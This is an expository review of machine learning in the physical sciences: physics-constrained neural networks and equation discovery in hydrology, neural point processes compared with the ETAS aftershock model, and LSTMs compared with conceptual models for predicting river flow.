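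Adding a free term is riskier, because it can account for effects that the equation should explain. If we measure only the storage, a model with *k* = 10 and a learned term of −*S*/10 reproduces it exactly as well as one with *k* = 5 and no extra term, so the fitted *k* is meaningless. Hydrologists call it equifinality when different parameters give the same output. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain models, warns that a learned term can also merge unrelated errors. If the rain gauge misses 1 mm a day and plants take up 3 mm, the best correction is −2 mm, which gives the right prediction but doesn't correspond to any process on the hillside.

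### Architectures that obey a law exactly

A modeller who doesn't trust any particular drainage rule can still build conservation of water into the network. The network then learns how to divide the stored water, but the total stays the same whatever its weights are. In a simple version, it outputs three positive numbers and divides each by their sum to get shares that add up to 1. If 50 mm is in store and the shares are 0.78, 0.18 and 0.04, then 39 mm stays, 9 mm reaches the river and 2 mm evaporates.

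The mass-conserving perceptron is a unit that learns from data while obeying conservation of mass. *Towards Interpretable Physical-Conceptual Catchment-Scale Hydrological Modeling using the Mass-Conserving-Perceptron* (2024) builds catchment models from these units and compares them with small LSTMs of 43 to 223 parameters. It treats the LSTM's score as an approximate upper limit for the catchment models, since no physical rule constrains the LSTM. This is reasonable only if the data record is long enough to keep the LSTM's estimation error small.

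Symmetries can be built in similarly. A molecule's energy doesn't depend on the order in which a chemist lists its atoms. If a network applies the same function to every atom and adds up the results, its output can't depend on the order either. The network doesn't have to learn this symmetry from examples, and the symmetry is guaranteed to hold for new molecules.

Even an exact conservation law may not hold for the measurements. If a gauge catches 10 mm of a 12 mm storm, a strictly conserving model has to make up for the missing 2 mm, perhaps by understating evaporation. Conservation also leaves much of the model undetermined. Even a store that never drained would conserve water. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) compared two ways of arranging mass-conserving units in 513 catchments, as traditional hydrological models and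 as freer networks. The two approaches selected the same layout in only 173 catchments, although they agreed on the number of stores in 386 and predicted about equally well overall. A model's layout of stores and flows may therefore be only one of several that fit the data.

It can be hard even to find out whether an unconstrained network conserves any physical quantity. *HydroTuring* (2026) is a set of 37 tests of whether hydrological models obey physical constraints on mass, energy and momentum. Only 11 could be applied to an LSTM for flood forecasting, set up as an average catchment with artificial weather, because it outputs only flow, and checking a water budget also requires storage and evaporation. The LSTM passed some of these, such as never producing more runoff than rain. But switching from daily to hourly records of the same weather changed its runoff volume by an amount equal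 to 73.8% of the rainfall. The LSTM has no input for the length of a time step, so it processed each hour's rate as a whole day's rain. In the store equation, *k* has a unit, so the same change only requires writing *k* as 120 hours instead of 5 days.

### A penalty for breaking an equation

A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, puts the equation into the training score. The network takes a time *t* and returns an estimate of the storage, *Ŝ*(*t*). For the store, training minimises

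$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\hat S(t_i)}{k}-Q_i\right)^2+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\frac{d\hat S}{dt}(t_j)-P(t_j)+\frac{\hat S(t_j)}{k}\right)^2+\left(\hat S(0)-50\right)^2$$

The first term compares the predicted outflow with *n* measured flows *Q*, and the last penalizes any difference from the known starting storage. The middle term checks the equation at *m* chosen times, called collocation points, which need no measurements. Suppose that at some point on day 3 the network gives a storage of 45 mm, falling by 7 mm a day. No rain is falling, so the storage should drop by 45/5 = 9 mm a day. The mismatch, called the residual, is 2 mm a day, and its square adds 4 to the middle sum. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the residual, and λ sets how much this matters relative to fitting the data.

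A PINN can violate the equation, whereas a solver that steps the equation forward departs from it only through rounding and step-size errors. A basic PINN also represents the solution for only one period of rainfall, so it has to be retrained for a different month. For forecasting, researchers can instead take an ordinary LSTM and add a penalty for violating physical laws to its loss.

PINNs can fail on surprisingly easy problems. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tried the convection equation,

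$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+\beta\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}=0,$$

whose solution is just the starting pattern sliding along at speed β. Starting from a sine wave, the error approached 100% once β passed 10. The network was large enough to represent the answer, so they blamed the penalty for making the loss hard to minimise. A smaller λ made training easier but gave solutions that broke the equation. Training on slow waves first and then speeding them up helped, as did training on one segment of time after another. These changes cut the error by a factor of ten to a hundred.

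Andersen and Matsubara (2026) give a different diagnosis in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*. A solution that is zero everywhere satisfies the convection equation exactly, so a network can start with the right wave, drop quickly to zero, and break the equation only during the drop. They found that the residual was small at the collocation points and large between them. The loss at fresh points stayed high while the training loss fell, the usual sign of overfitting. On the wave equation, a high-precision PINN that worked with 10,201 collocation points failed with 144, but worked with 144 when they also penalised sharp changes in the residual. This is direct evidence of overfitting on these two equations, though they accept that others, such as the Allen–Cahn equation, are hard to optimise.

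Even a properly trained PINN may have solved the wrong equation. McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, deliberately gave networks wrong coefficients. For one fluid flow in a box, errors of 5 to 100% in the coefficient changed the solution by 26 to 71%, yet the training loss stayed within its normal range. They also propose a check. In the store's case, compute *A* = *P* − *dŜ*/*dt* and *B* = *Ŝ* from the trained network at many times. The coefficient the network actually follows is then approximately

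$$\widehat{1/k}=\frac{\sum AB}{\sum B^2}.$$

If someone types *k* = 10 by mistake, a well-trained network will predict a loss of 5 mm a day at 50 mm of storage, and the formula will return 0.1. For one standard equation, the check flagged every network whose coefficient was off by 2% or more, and wrongly flagged 3 of 300 correct ones. The check only shows which coefficient the network encodes, so someone still has to know the right one. Including a lot of flow data in the loss would also help, because the wrong *k* would then conflict with the measurements.

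### Theory-derived inputs

The loosest method runs a scientific model first and feeds its results to a network as additional inputs. *Enhancing predictive skills in physically-consistent way* (2021) describes an LSTM that received both weather data and the flow simulated by PRMS, a physics-based runoff model. For the small store, the network would receive the table's outflow column along with the rain, and would learn when to rely on the outflow values.

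This is easy to set up and needs no derivatives of the scientific model. But nothing forces the network to use the simulation, and its output can violate any law that the simulation satisfies. The network may also learn to correct errors that are specific to the training period. If PRMS overestimated flow by 10% in wet years, a network that learned to subtract 10% could make predictions worse in a drought.

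### Finding the equation from data

All these methods need some theory to begin with, but researchers can also search for an equation in the measurements. *Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) introduced SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which rests on the assumption that the equations for most physical systems have only a few important terms.

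The user first lists candidate terms, which for the store could be a constant, *S*, *S*² and *P*, and then estimates how fast the storage changes. In the table, those rates are −10, +12, −10.4 and −8.32 mm a day. Least squares finds the weighted sum of candidates that best matches them. SINDy then deletes every term whose coefficient is below a cutoff, refits the rest, and repeats until nothing changes. With the four clean rows above, the result is exactly *P* − 0.2*S*.

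In a harder test, Brunton and colleagues used the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic behaviour. From a library of all 56 products of the three variables up to fifth order, SINDy selected the seven correct terms, with coefficients within 0.03% of their true values. For fluid flow behind a cylinder, it found the quadratic form that experts had taken decades to work out, but only when the data included the period before the flow settled into a regular oscillation. Without those data, it returned cubic terms that described the settled flow but got the underlying dynamics wrong.

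Noise causes trouble because SINDy works with rates of change. If readings of 50 and 40 mm are each off by 1 mm in opposite directions, an error of about 2% in the storage becomes a 20% error in the rate. Brunton and colleagues reported that the method tolerated noise well, but in the Lorenz test they added the noise directly to the rates, which avoids this amplification. *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology* (2025) gave SINDy simulated measurements of an oscillating chemical reaction. SINDy recovered the equations exactly from clean data, but failed with 5% noise, with one of the three variables missing, and with a library that lacked the necessary terms.

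The cutoff also needs care. If the store drains at *S*²/250, the true coefficient is 0.004, and a cutoff of 0.01 deletes the correct term even though it accounts for 10 mm a day at 50 mm of storage. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026) therefore recommends rescaling the candidates to similar sizes first.

Symbolic regression builds its own terms instead of choosing from a finished list. It usually starts with a population of random formulas made of pieces such as +, ×, *S* and constants, then repeatedly keeps the better ones and alters and recombines them. The user gets the most accurate formula found at each level of complexity and chooses among them. The search could find that drainage is proportional to *S* to the power 1.7, which a library of whole-number powers would miss. The drawback is computing time, which Vinuesa and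 colleagues note grows exponentially with the size of the search space. Newer systems use language models to propose whole programs instead.

Some theory makes the search much easier. Rackauckas and colleagues simulated predators *y* and prey *x*, with few measurements of the predators. They assumed that they knew the prey's birth rate α and that predators die at a constant rate θ, and left the interactions to two networks:

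$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\alpha x+\text{NN}_1(x,y),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-\theta y+\text{NN}_2(x,y)$$

Sparse regression on the trained networks' outputs recovered the correct interaction terms, both multiples of *xy*. SINDy alone, using smoothed rates from the same measurements, did not recover the equations. The trained networks could supply values at any moment, and because some terms were already known, fewer remained to be found.

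### Does built-in physics make a model interpretable?

People often claim that building scientific knowledge into a model makes it more transparent. In *Beyond Classification and Prediction*, the philosopher of science Helen Meskhidze examined two cases from astronomy and found that only one supports this claim. Her standard is functional transparency, which means knowing the high-level rules a system follows to get from input to output.

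In the first case, Moschou and colleagues trained a PINN to model the region at the edge of the solar system where the solar wind's speed drops abruptly below the speed of sound. The training data came from PLUTO, an existing simulation program, and the loss penalized breaking the gas equation and its starting and boundary conditions. The PINN needed a fraction of the data an ordinary network would, and it estimated a constant in the equation that describes how the gas exchanges energy with its surroundings. Meskhidze sees no gain in transparency, because the developers could not tell how the network was balancing the terms of its loss. She thinks this does little harm, because the network is a faster substitute for a simulation that scientists already understand, and anyone who wants an explanation can run PLUTO.

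Martin and Schaub modelled gravity near asteroids, where a spacecraft might land. They could not rely on the standard formula, which breaks down close to an irregular body. Over three papers, they built a law relating gravitational potential to acceleration into the network's loss function, changed the architecture, rescaled the outputs and added an approximate gravity model. Meskhidze argues that these repeated adjustments made it more likely that the network was really using the physics, and so made the network more interpretable.

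Meskhidze's verdict on the PINN seems right, but the asteroid case is less clear. The new architecture was a general-purpose design that helped training converge, and she grants that some of the changes would have been possible with ordinary networks. The researchers learned how their design choices affected the results, which is useful but isn't a direct check of what the network computes.

Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, question whether short equations are interpretable either. All 16 papers in their table of earlier work relied on sparsity, meaning short formulas with familiar functions, and only two also required the terms to have a known physical mechanism. Their counterexample is a beam that bends by *u* under a force *F*, to which someone fits

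$$u=\lambda_1F-\lambda_2F^2.$$

An engineer recognises a springy response in the first term and stiffening in the second, but only because engineers already know how beams behave. If *F* were hours of study and *u* a test result, the formula would be just as short, but nobody could say what its terms represent. A short formula can also extrapolate badly. With λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 0.1, this one predicts that a force of 20 doesn't bend the beam at all.

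Under one proposed definition, a learned model in the physical sciences is interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it supplies an empirical part of a model they derived that way. By this standard, Kepler's laws of planetary motion were short but not interpretable until Newton derived them about 70 years later. Sparsity still has some value, because scientists are more likely to later derive a short formula than a network with thousands of weights.

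Under this definition, the store model *dS*/*dt* = *P* − NN(*S*) counts as interpretable even if nobody can follow the network's arithmetic, because the budget follows from conservation of mass and the network represents drainage. Rudin and colleagues define interpretability by whether people can follow the reasoning, so for them the network would still need a readable form, such as a plotted curve. A flood forecaster who has to judge tonight's warning probably needs a model whose reasoning can be followed, while a hydrologist studying how hillsides drain needs one that is interpretable in the first sense. Rowan and Doostan also accept that a truly new principle can't be interpretable when someone discovers it, since there is nothing more basic to derive it from.

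A less radical discovery can become interpretable soon afterwards. *Harnessing Machine Learning to Guide Scientific Understanding* (Dillavou, 2024) describes how Colen, Vitelli and colleagues studied water droplets moving single file through a narrow channel, where the standard equation missed part of the motion. They trained one network to convert droplet density into a hidden quantity, allowed only linear operations to move that quantity forward in time, and used a second network to convert it back. Because the middle step was linear, SINDy could summarise it in five terms. One term indicated dispersion, meaning that wave speed depends on frequency, which the standard equation leaves out. The team then derived that term from how the droplets push on each other through the fluid. With the term added, the equation had a slightly larger prediction error than other machine-learning models of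 the same droplets, but it accounted for behaviour near the shock front that the standard equation had missed.

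## Can neural networks beat the standard aftershock model at forecasting earthquakes?

Seismologists can't predict when a particular fault will produce its next large earthquake, because they have found no clear warning signal. But after a large earthquake, they can forecast roughly how many others will follow and where. The standard model is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model (ETAS), introduced in 1988. Government agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland use versions of it. A common version has nine parameters, while some earthquake catalogues now list more than 100,000 events. With that much data, one might expect a flexible model to outperform a restricted one that is even slightly wrong.

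### How ETAS works

ETAS calculates a rate λ, the number of earthquakes to expect per day and per square kilometre at a given time and place. It adds a constant background rate μ to a contribution from every past earthquake:

$$\lambda(t,x)=\mu+\sum_{i:\,t_i<t} g(t-t_i,\;r_i,\;m_i)$$

Here *t*ᵢ is the time of a past earthquake, *r*ᵢ its distance from the place in question and *m*ᵢ its magnitude. Each aftershock joins the sum when it happens and can trigger its own aftershocks, which is why the model is called "epidemic".

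Ignoring location, suppose a region has 0.2 background earthquakes a day. A magnitude 5 earthquake three days ago adds 0.36 a day and a magnitude 3 yesterday adds 0.02, for a total of 0.58. If an earthquake happens now, the chance under the model that the magnitude 5 triggered it is 0.36/0.58, or 62%. A seismologist can therefore trace any forecast to the background rate and specific past earthquakes. Fitting the model usually alternates between estimating these shares for every earthquake in the catalogue and adjusting the parameters to match.

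The function *g* is the triggering kernel. Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, use the form

$$g(t,r,m)=\frac{k\,e^{a(m-M_c)}\;e^{-t/\tau}}{(t+c)^{1+\omega}\,\bigl(r^2+d\,e^{\gamma(m-M_c)}\bigr)^{1+\rho}}$$

where *M*c is the magnitude above which the catalogue is practically complete. The eight other letters besides *t*, *r* and *m* are parameters that the data determine, and μ is the ninth.

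The time part follows the Omori–Utsu law, an empirical rule that the aftershock rate falls roughly in proportion to one over the time elapsed. If ω is near zero, the rate ten days after an earthquake is about a tenth of the rate after one day. The factor with τ speeds up the decay after a long time, often a couple of years. The distance part also falls off as a power law, and *d* and γ set how far aftershocks spread from a larger earthquake.

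To find how the total number of direct aftershocks depends on magnitude, integrate the kernel over the whole plane. With *D* = *d*e^(γ(*m*−*M*c)),

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{2\pi r\,dr}{(r^2+D)^{1+\rho}}=\frac{\pi}{\rho D^{\rho}},\qquad\text{so the total grows as}\qquad e^{(a-\rho\gamma)(m-M_c)}.$$

If *a* − ργ is 2, one more unit of magnitude multiplies the number of aftershocks by e², or about 7.4, and three more units multiply it by about 400. Real values can be much lower. *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhu, 2026) lists parameters for two regions of southern California that give about 0.89 and 0.87, so one more unit there multiplies the number by only about 2.4.

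ETAS takes the magnitudes themselves from the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which their probability density is

$$f(m)=\beta e^{-\beta(m-M_c)}.$$

At a typical β of 2.3, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. This outweighs the factor of 7.4, so magnitude 4 earthquakes together trigger about 35% more aftershocks than magnitude 5 earthquakes do. Small earthquakes may therefore be worth including in a forecast even if only the large ones matter to the public.

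### What ETAS gets wrong

Seismologists generally accept that ETAS is misspecified. Every term in its sum is positive, so a past earthquake can only raise the rate, but fault slip can also relieve stress and make nearby earthquakes less likely. Its background rate is constant, but real background activity drifts. ETAS also models swarms poorly. These are clusters of earthquakes that no large earthquake triggered.

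The standard kernel is isotropic, meaning it depends on distance but not direction. Real aftershocks tend to line up along the fault that broke. After the magnitude 7.5 Noto Peninsula earthquake in Japan in January 2024, they stretched roughly 150 km from northeast to southwest. Zhu points out that an isotropic model can forecast little more than a circular zone in the first hours. The forecast begins to follow the fault only as aftershocks accumulate and each adds its own circle.

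### What neural point processes replace

ETAS is a point process, a model of events that happen at particular times and places. A neural point process keeps this framework but learns some or all of the formulas that seismologists wrote by hand. In an early design, a recurrent network summarizes past events as a list of numbers, which replaces ETAS's sum over past earthquakes. A second network turns the list into an earthquake rate.

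Later designs also model location. In DeepSTPP and AutoSTPP, past events still trigger new ones, but a network learns the kernel. AutoSTPP's kernel can extend farther in one direction than another. NSTPP gradually reshapes a simple probability map into a complicated one. DSTPP and SMASH generate events from random noise, much as image generators produce pictures.

Models that output a rate can be scored on held-out earthquakes with the log-likelihood for point processes:

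$$\log L=\sum_i\log\lambda(t_i,x_i)-\int\!\!\int\lambda(t,x)\,dx\,dt$$

The first term is higher when the model forecasts a high rate at the times and places where earthquakes happen. The second subtracts the total number of earthquakes forecast, so a model can't score well just by forecasting them everywhere. The score splits into a part for timing and a part for location.

### How leaked data produced false wins

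All five models had good published results on earthquakes, but none had been compared with a full version of ETAS. Much of the evidence came from a Japanese dataset that Chen, Amos and Nickel introduced in 2021. Stockman and colleagues found serious problems with the dataset.

Chen and colleagues cut the record into month-long segments and assigned them alternately to training and testing. This caused data leakage, meaning that the model trained on information a real forecaster would not have had. Suppose a magnitude 6 earthquake strikes in a test month and its aftershocks continue into the next month, which is in the training set. The model has then trained on the aftershocks of an earthquake it is supposed to forecast. A network with many parameters can store such facts, whereas ETAS has no parameter that could record that a particular stretch of coast was active at a particular time.

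The dataset also left out November 2010 to December 2011 as an outlier. That period includes the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake, the largest ever recorded in Japan, and forecasters most need to get the aftershocks of such earthquakes right. The comparison models were also weak, because the only self-exciting process like ETAS among them ignored location.

Stockman and colleagues restored the missing period, then trained the models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. The table shows each model's information gain, which is how much higher its average log-likelihood per earthquake is than that of a model with a constant rate everywhere.

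| Model | Original Japanese dataset | Corrected dataset |
|---|---|---|
| NSTPP | 11.26 | 1.99 |
| DeepSTPP | 11.77 | 2.95 |
| AutoSTPP | 12.16 | 2.76 |

AutoSTPP's original score means that it gave each earthquake about 190,000 times the probability density that the constant-rate model did. After the correction, the factor was about 16. The team changed the split and restored Tohoku at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from leakage alone. On the corrected data, ETAS was best at forecasting location, while DeepSTPP was marginally better at timing. The team attributes the timing result to gaps in the catalogue, which has no Japanese earthquakes below magnitude 4 after 2009. They advise against using the dataset at all.

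### EarthquakeNPP

Their replacement, the EarthquakeNPP benchmark, appeared in its final form in 2026. It covers California from 1971 to 2021 and always tests models on a later period than the one they were trained on. Some of its catalogues cover the whole state and others a single fault zone, with between 12,426 and 128,265 earthquakes for training. None of the five neural models beat ETAS overall.

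The team scored NSTPP, DeepSTPP and AutoSTPP by log-likelihood. These models came close to ETAS on timing and occasionally scored slightly higher, but ETAS was clearly better on location in every catalogue. DSTPP and SMASH don't provide a likelihood, so the team used tests from the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project that compares forecasting models. At the start of every day, each model simulates the next 24 hours 10,000 times. It passes that day's number test if the actual number of earthquakes is not too extreme compared with the simulated numbers. A similar test checks location.

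| Catalogue | ETAS: number / location | SMASH: number / location | DSTPP: number / location |
|---|---|---|---|
| All California (ComCat) | 95.8% / 92.0% | 86.2% / 68.6% | 86.7% / 88.6% |
| Southern California (SCEDC) | 92.6% / 88.3% | 69.6% / 51.1% | 27.4% / 6.1% |
| San Jacinto (QTM) | 95.4% / 91.7% | 81.7% / 55.6% | 85.7% / 85.7% |
| Salton Sea (QTM) | 93.6% / 90.9% | 75.8% / 53.6% | 87.7% / 88.8% |
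| San Jacinto (White) | 88.3% / 86.6% | 69.3% / 84.5% | 0.5% / 30.9% |

ETAS passed on the most days in every row, but it was not always the best calibrated. If a model is well calibrated, the actual count should fall equally often in each tenth of its simulated range. DSTPP came closer to this pattern than ETAS on the statewide catalogue, with a maximum deviation of 0.116 against 0.222. All the models underestimated the busiest days.

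The comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks in general than the headline result suggests, because none of the five received magnitudes, so they could not distinguish a magnitude 7 earthquake from a magnitude 3. DeepSTPP and AutoSTPP also received only the latest 20 earthquakes, which can all occur within minutes of a large one, while ETAS used the whole history. As expected, the networks fell furthest behind ETAS during the 2010 El Mayor–Cucapah and 2019 Ridgecrest sequences, which began with earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.1. They did better in quiet periods, when the constant background rate of ETAS is a disadvantage, and DeepSTPP beat ETAS on timing during a 2017 swarm near the Salton Sea.

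The team also used ETAS to simulate an artificial California catalogue with 117,550 training earthquakes, so ETAS was the correct model for that data. The networks again came close to ETAS on timing but failed on location. Since they couldn't reproduce its spatial pattern even with plentiful data that followed it, their failure on the real data doesn't show that ETAS describes nature well.

ETAS is also slow to fit. Fitting compares every earthquake with all the earlier ones, so doubling the catalogue roughly quadruples the work. Fitting ETAS to the statewide catalogue took nine hours, compared with 16 minutes for DeepSTPP on graphics processors. But forecasters also need thousands of simulations a day, and NSTPP, DeepSTPP and AutoSTPP ran these too slowly to be included in the daily tests.

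### Neural models of timing alone

Neural networks had done better when the models left out location. In 2023, Dascher-Cousineau and colleagues extended a neural model of timing to include magnitudes, and Stockman, Lawson and Werner adapted another to target larger earthquakes. Both teams reported moderate improvements over a version of ETAS for timing alone. A later retest of the second model was less favourable. In three test periods from the 2016–2017 earthquakes in central Italy, the model scored higher than ETAS on timing for 43.6%, 50.8% and 59.3% of the earthquakes, and the last period had only 150 earthquakes.

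That retest comes from *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presented a hybrid model called Fusion in August. Fusion gives a neural network inputs derived from theory, in this case from ETAS. An LSTM summarises the times and magnitudes of the latest 20 earthquakes. For any time after the last of these, ETAS supplies the number of further earthquakes expected by then. Another network combines that number with the LSTM's summary to produce its own expected total, and the slope of that total over time is the forecast rate. Certain weights can't be negative, which keeps the total from falling as time passes.

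Fusion gave a higher timing score than ETAS to 54.9%, 58.4% and 57.3% of the earthquakes in the same Italian periods. It also had the best average timing score on all five Californian catalogues. In these comparisons, though, Fusion received small earthquakes as inputs while ETAS received only those of magnitude 3 and above. (Both had to forecast only the latter.) The paper also reports Fusion's scores with the same restricted input, which changes the picture:

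| Catalogue | ETAS, magnitude 3+ | Fusion, magnitude 3+ | Fusion with small earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All California (ComCat) | −2.41 | −2.44 | −2.35 |
| Southern California (SCEDC) | −1.33 | −1.38 | −1.16 |
| Central Italy (third period) | −0.36 | −0.47 | −0.21 |
| Salton Sea (QTM) | −6.76 | −5.19 | −4.30 |
| San Jacinto (QTM) | −9.32 | −6.48 | −5.85 |
| San Jacinto (White) | −7.83 | −6.14 | −6.16 |

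These are average log-likelihoods for timing, where higher is better. With equal inputs, ETAS leads in the first three rows, although its margins in the first two are smaller than Fusion's variation between training runs. Fusion leads by a wide margin in the three local catalogues, which contain few large earthquakes. Based on the Gutenberg–Richter slope fitted for San Jacinto, only about 240 of the 21,291 earthquakes in its QTM catalogue would reach magnitude 3. The poor ETAS scores in the local catalogues may therefore partly reflect estimation error.

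Xiong and colleagues restricted ETAS to larger earthquakes because missing events bias its parameters. This is reasonable for Italy, where detection of small earthquakes varied a lot during the sequence. They also ran ETAS with small Italian earthquakes, and Fusion still generally performed better. The reason is less convincing for California, because Stockman and colleagues had fitted ETAS down to the magnitude above which they considered each catalogue complete. Without the same comparison for California, we can't separate the benefit of the network from the benefit of extra data.

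Fusion did not consistently improve magnitude forecasts. The Gutenberg–Richter law, a short formula from the 1940s, scored better in five of the six catalogues. When the LSTM's summary of recent events also influenced the magnitude forecast, the scores generally got worse and varied more between runs. The law still seems to forecast the size of the next earthquake about as well as any other method.

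### Forecasting a map

Zhu's QuakeGen, from July 2026, is the strongest evidence so far that a neural model can match ETAS on location. It divides the region into a grid and uses a diffusion model to generate whole maps of future earthquakes, rather than modeling them one at a time. Zhu tested it on the Salton Sea and San Jacinto regions from EarthquakeNPP. For forecasts one day ahead, its spatial information gain was 1.66, compared with 1.49 for ETAS, and its timing score was 0.38, compared with 0.27.

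The ETAS baseline in that test left out aftershocks triggered by other earthquakes within the forecast period. It typically forecast 80% of the actual number for one day and 63% for a week, so part of QuakeGen's lead came from this omission. When Zhu simulated the full ETAS cascade for eight individual sequences, the two models tracked the counts about equally well. That is still a good result for QuakeGen, which in this test was trained only on global catalogues, while ETAS had parameters fitted to each region.

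QuakeGen's clearest advantage was over a simpler model that the US Geological Survey uses for public aftershock forecasts. Using data from the first 1.6 hours after the Noto earthquake, QuakeGen reproduced the long, narrow zone of aftershocks, while the simpler model forecast a broad circle. But after the magnitude 8.8 Kamchatka earthquake, QuakeGen captured only part of the rupture's length and forecast too few aftershocks. Such earthquakes are rare, so a model that learns from past earthquakes has few examples of them.

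### When one sequence decides the ranking

Models are also hard to compare because large earthquakes are rare. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Igilik, 2026) forecasts weekly counts of earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 and above in 17 large grid cells across the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains of Central Asia. For a blind test, Igilik finalized the code and trained every model on data up to the end of 2023 before downloading the earthquake records for January 2024 to September 2026.

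Over the whole period, a small neural network did better than ETAS, with a deviance (a measure of misfit; lower is better) of 0.570 against 0.592. But that period included a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in January 2024, which produced 45 events in one cell in one week. From May 2024 onward, ETAS did slightly better, at 0.305 against 0.311.

The network won over the full period despite forecasting the burst poorly. It never forecast more than 2.1 earthquakes for any cell and week. ETAS did even worse in the week after the burst, forecasting 0.076 earthquakes when eight occurred. Igilik had fitted a separate timing-only ETAS to each cell, and this cell had only 30 earthquakes in 14 years of training data, none above magnitude 6.1. The fitted decay exponent had reached its upper limit of 3, at which the aftershock rate after ten days is about a thousandth of the rate after one day. The network had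 learned from all 17 cells together, so the comparison was partly between pooled and unpooled data. A linear model did worst, extrapolating from the burst to forecast 9,957 earthquakes in one cell in one week.

ETAS also underestimated how often a cell would have three or more earthquakes in a week. Igilik had turned each ETAS rate into a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean μ. Over the blind test, these distributions implied 0.39 such cases, but seven occurred. Igilik then added one parameter, α, which raises the variance to μ + αμ² and leaves the mean unchanged. For a cell that averages 0.1 earthquakes a week, an α of 5 raises the chance of three or more from about 0.00015 to 0.004. ETAS with a fitted α forecast 4.16 cases, and the neural network, which estimated a separate α for every cell and week, forecast 5.84. Both are statistically consistent with seven. In an earlier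 test period, the network's separate estimates were no better than the single shared parameter for weeks with three or more earthquakes, and worse for weeks with two or more.

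## Can a physical model match neural networks at predicting river flow?

Neural networks clearly beat hydrologists' physical models at predicting river flow, though they have not clearly beaten ETAS at forecasting earthquakes. From 2018 on, LSTMs trained on hundreds of catchments outscored models built from soil and groundwater stores. Hybrid models then closed much of the gap, and in November 2026 Xia closed most of what remained with a model that uses only equations to make its daily predictions.

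### How to score a river model

Hydrologists usually use the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which compares a model's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the river's average flow:

$$\text{NSE}=1-\frac{\sum_t (Q_t-\hat Q_t)^2}{\sum_t (Q_t-\bar Q)^2}$$

Here *Q*ₜ is the measured flow on day *t*, *Q̂*ₜ is the model's prediction and *Q̄* is the average measured flow. A perfect model scores 1 and the constant guess scores 0. Models that do worse than the constant guess score below 0, with no lower limit.

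| Day | Measured flow (mm) | Predicted flow (mm) | Squared error | Squared gap from the average (5 mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 49 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 12 | 76 |

This model's NSE is 1 − 12/76, or 0.84. Three quarters of its error comes from the flood on day 3, so NSE depends heavily on high flows. It also depends on timing. A model that predicted the right flows a day late (2, 2, 4, 12 and 6 mm) would score −0.70.

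Rainfall timing also affects comparisons between studies. Xia found that an older version of the standard US weather data assigns most rain to the day after it fell. Training a model on that version and predicting from the newer one, or the reverse, lowers its NSE by about 0.2, which is more than most of the differences between models below. The scores below are medians across catchments because a few nearly dry rivers have hugely negative scores that would dominate an average.

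### Why LSTMs won

HBV, a Swedish model that hydrologists still use widely, is a typical conceptual model. Its stores represent processes averaged over a whole catchment. Below a threshold temperature, precipitation joins a snowpack. Above the threshold, the snow melts at a fixed rate per degree. If that rate is 3 mm per degree per day, the snowpack loses 12 mm on a day that is 4 °C above the threshold. Rain and meltwater enter the soil, and some evaporates, depending on the weather and how wet the soil is. Water that the soil can't hold drains into further stores for quick flow, slower underground flow and groundwater. A final step delays the water on its way to the gauge. One common version has 20 parameters.

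Hydrologists normally fit a physical model to one river at a time, because it performs much worse when fitted to many rivers together. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues trained a single LSTM on 531 US basins in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (2019), giving it each basin's weather and fixed attributes. It beat both the hydrological models fitted across the region and those fitted to individual basins. Pooling the data lets a network learn from one river how a similar river might respond to a storm that the second river hasn't yet had, a benefit Liu and colleagues call "data synergy".

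The size of the LSTM's lead depends on the setup. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025) quotes an NSE of 0.821 for LSTMs on the 531 US basins, against 0.705 for the Sacramento model, another conceptual model. But the 0.821 came from averaging ten networks, each given three weather datasets at once. Liu and colleagues give 0.72 as the standard LSTM score with only one of those datasets, on a slightly different set of basins.

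A British comparison is cleaner. *To bucket or not to bucket?* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2024) fitted a close relative of HBV to each of 669 basins, using whichever of two fitting methods worked better. The HBV-like model scored 0.76, and a single LSTM scored 0.87.

Grey Nearing and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the records held more information about how catchments behave than hydrological theory had used. If a network predicts flow better than a physical model from the same weather and catchment attributes, the information it used must have been in those inputs. Xia reviews several other explanations for the gap and finds that they account for little of it. Letting a model break the water balance explains only a small part, as do differences in training, and the gap isn't an artefact of NSE.

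### Closing the gap with hybrids

An LSTM can in effect create or lose water, but this explains little of its lead in accuracy. In 2021 Hoedt and colleagues built an LSTM that conserves mass exactly, and it came within 0.02 NSE of the ordinary one. Conserving mass does make predictions worse where the weather data are wrong, such as when gauges miss some of the rain. In the British study, 44 basins had a negative NSE under a hybrid that conserves mass, compared with 3 under the LSTM. Most of the 44 were also among the worst basins for the conceptual model alone, which suggests faulty input data.

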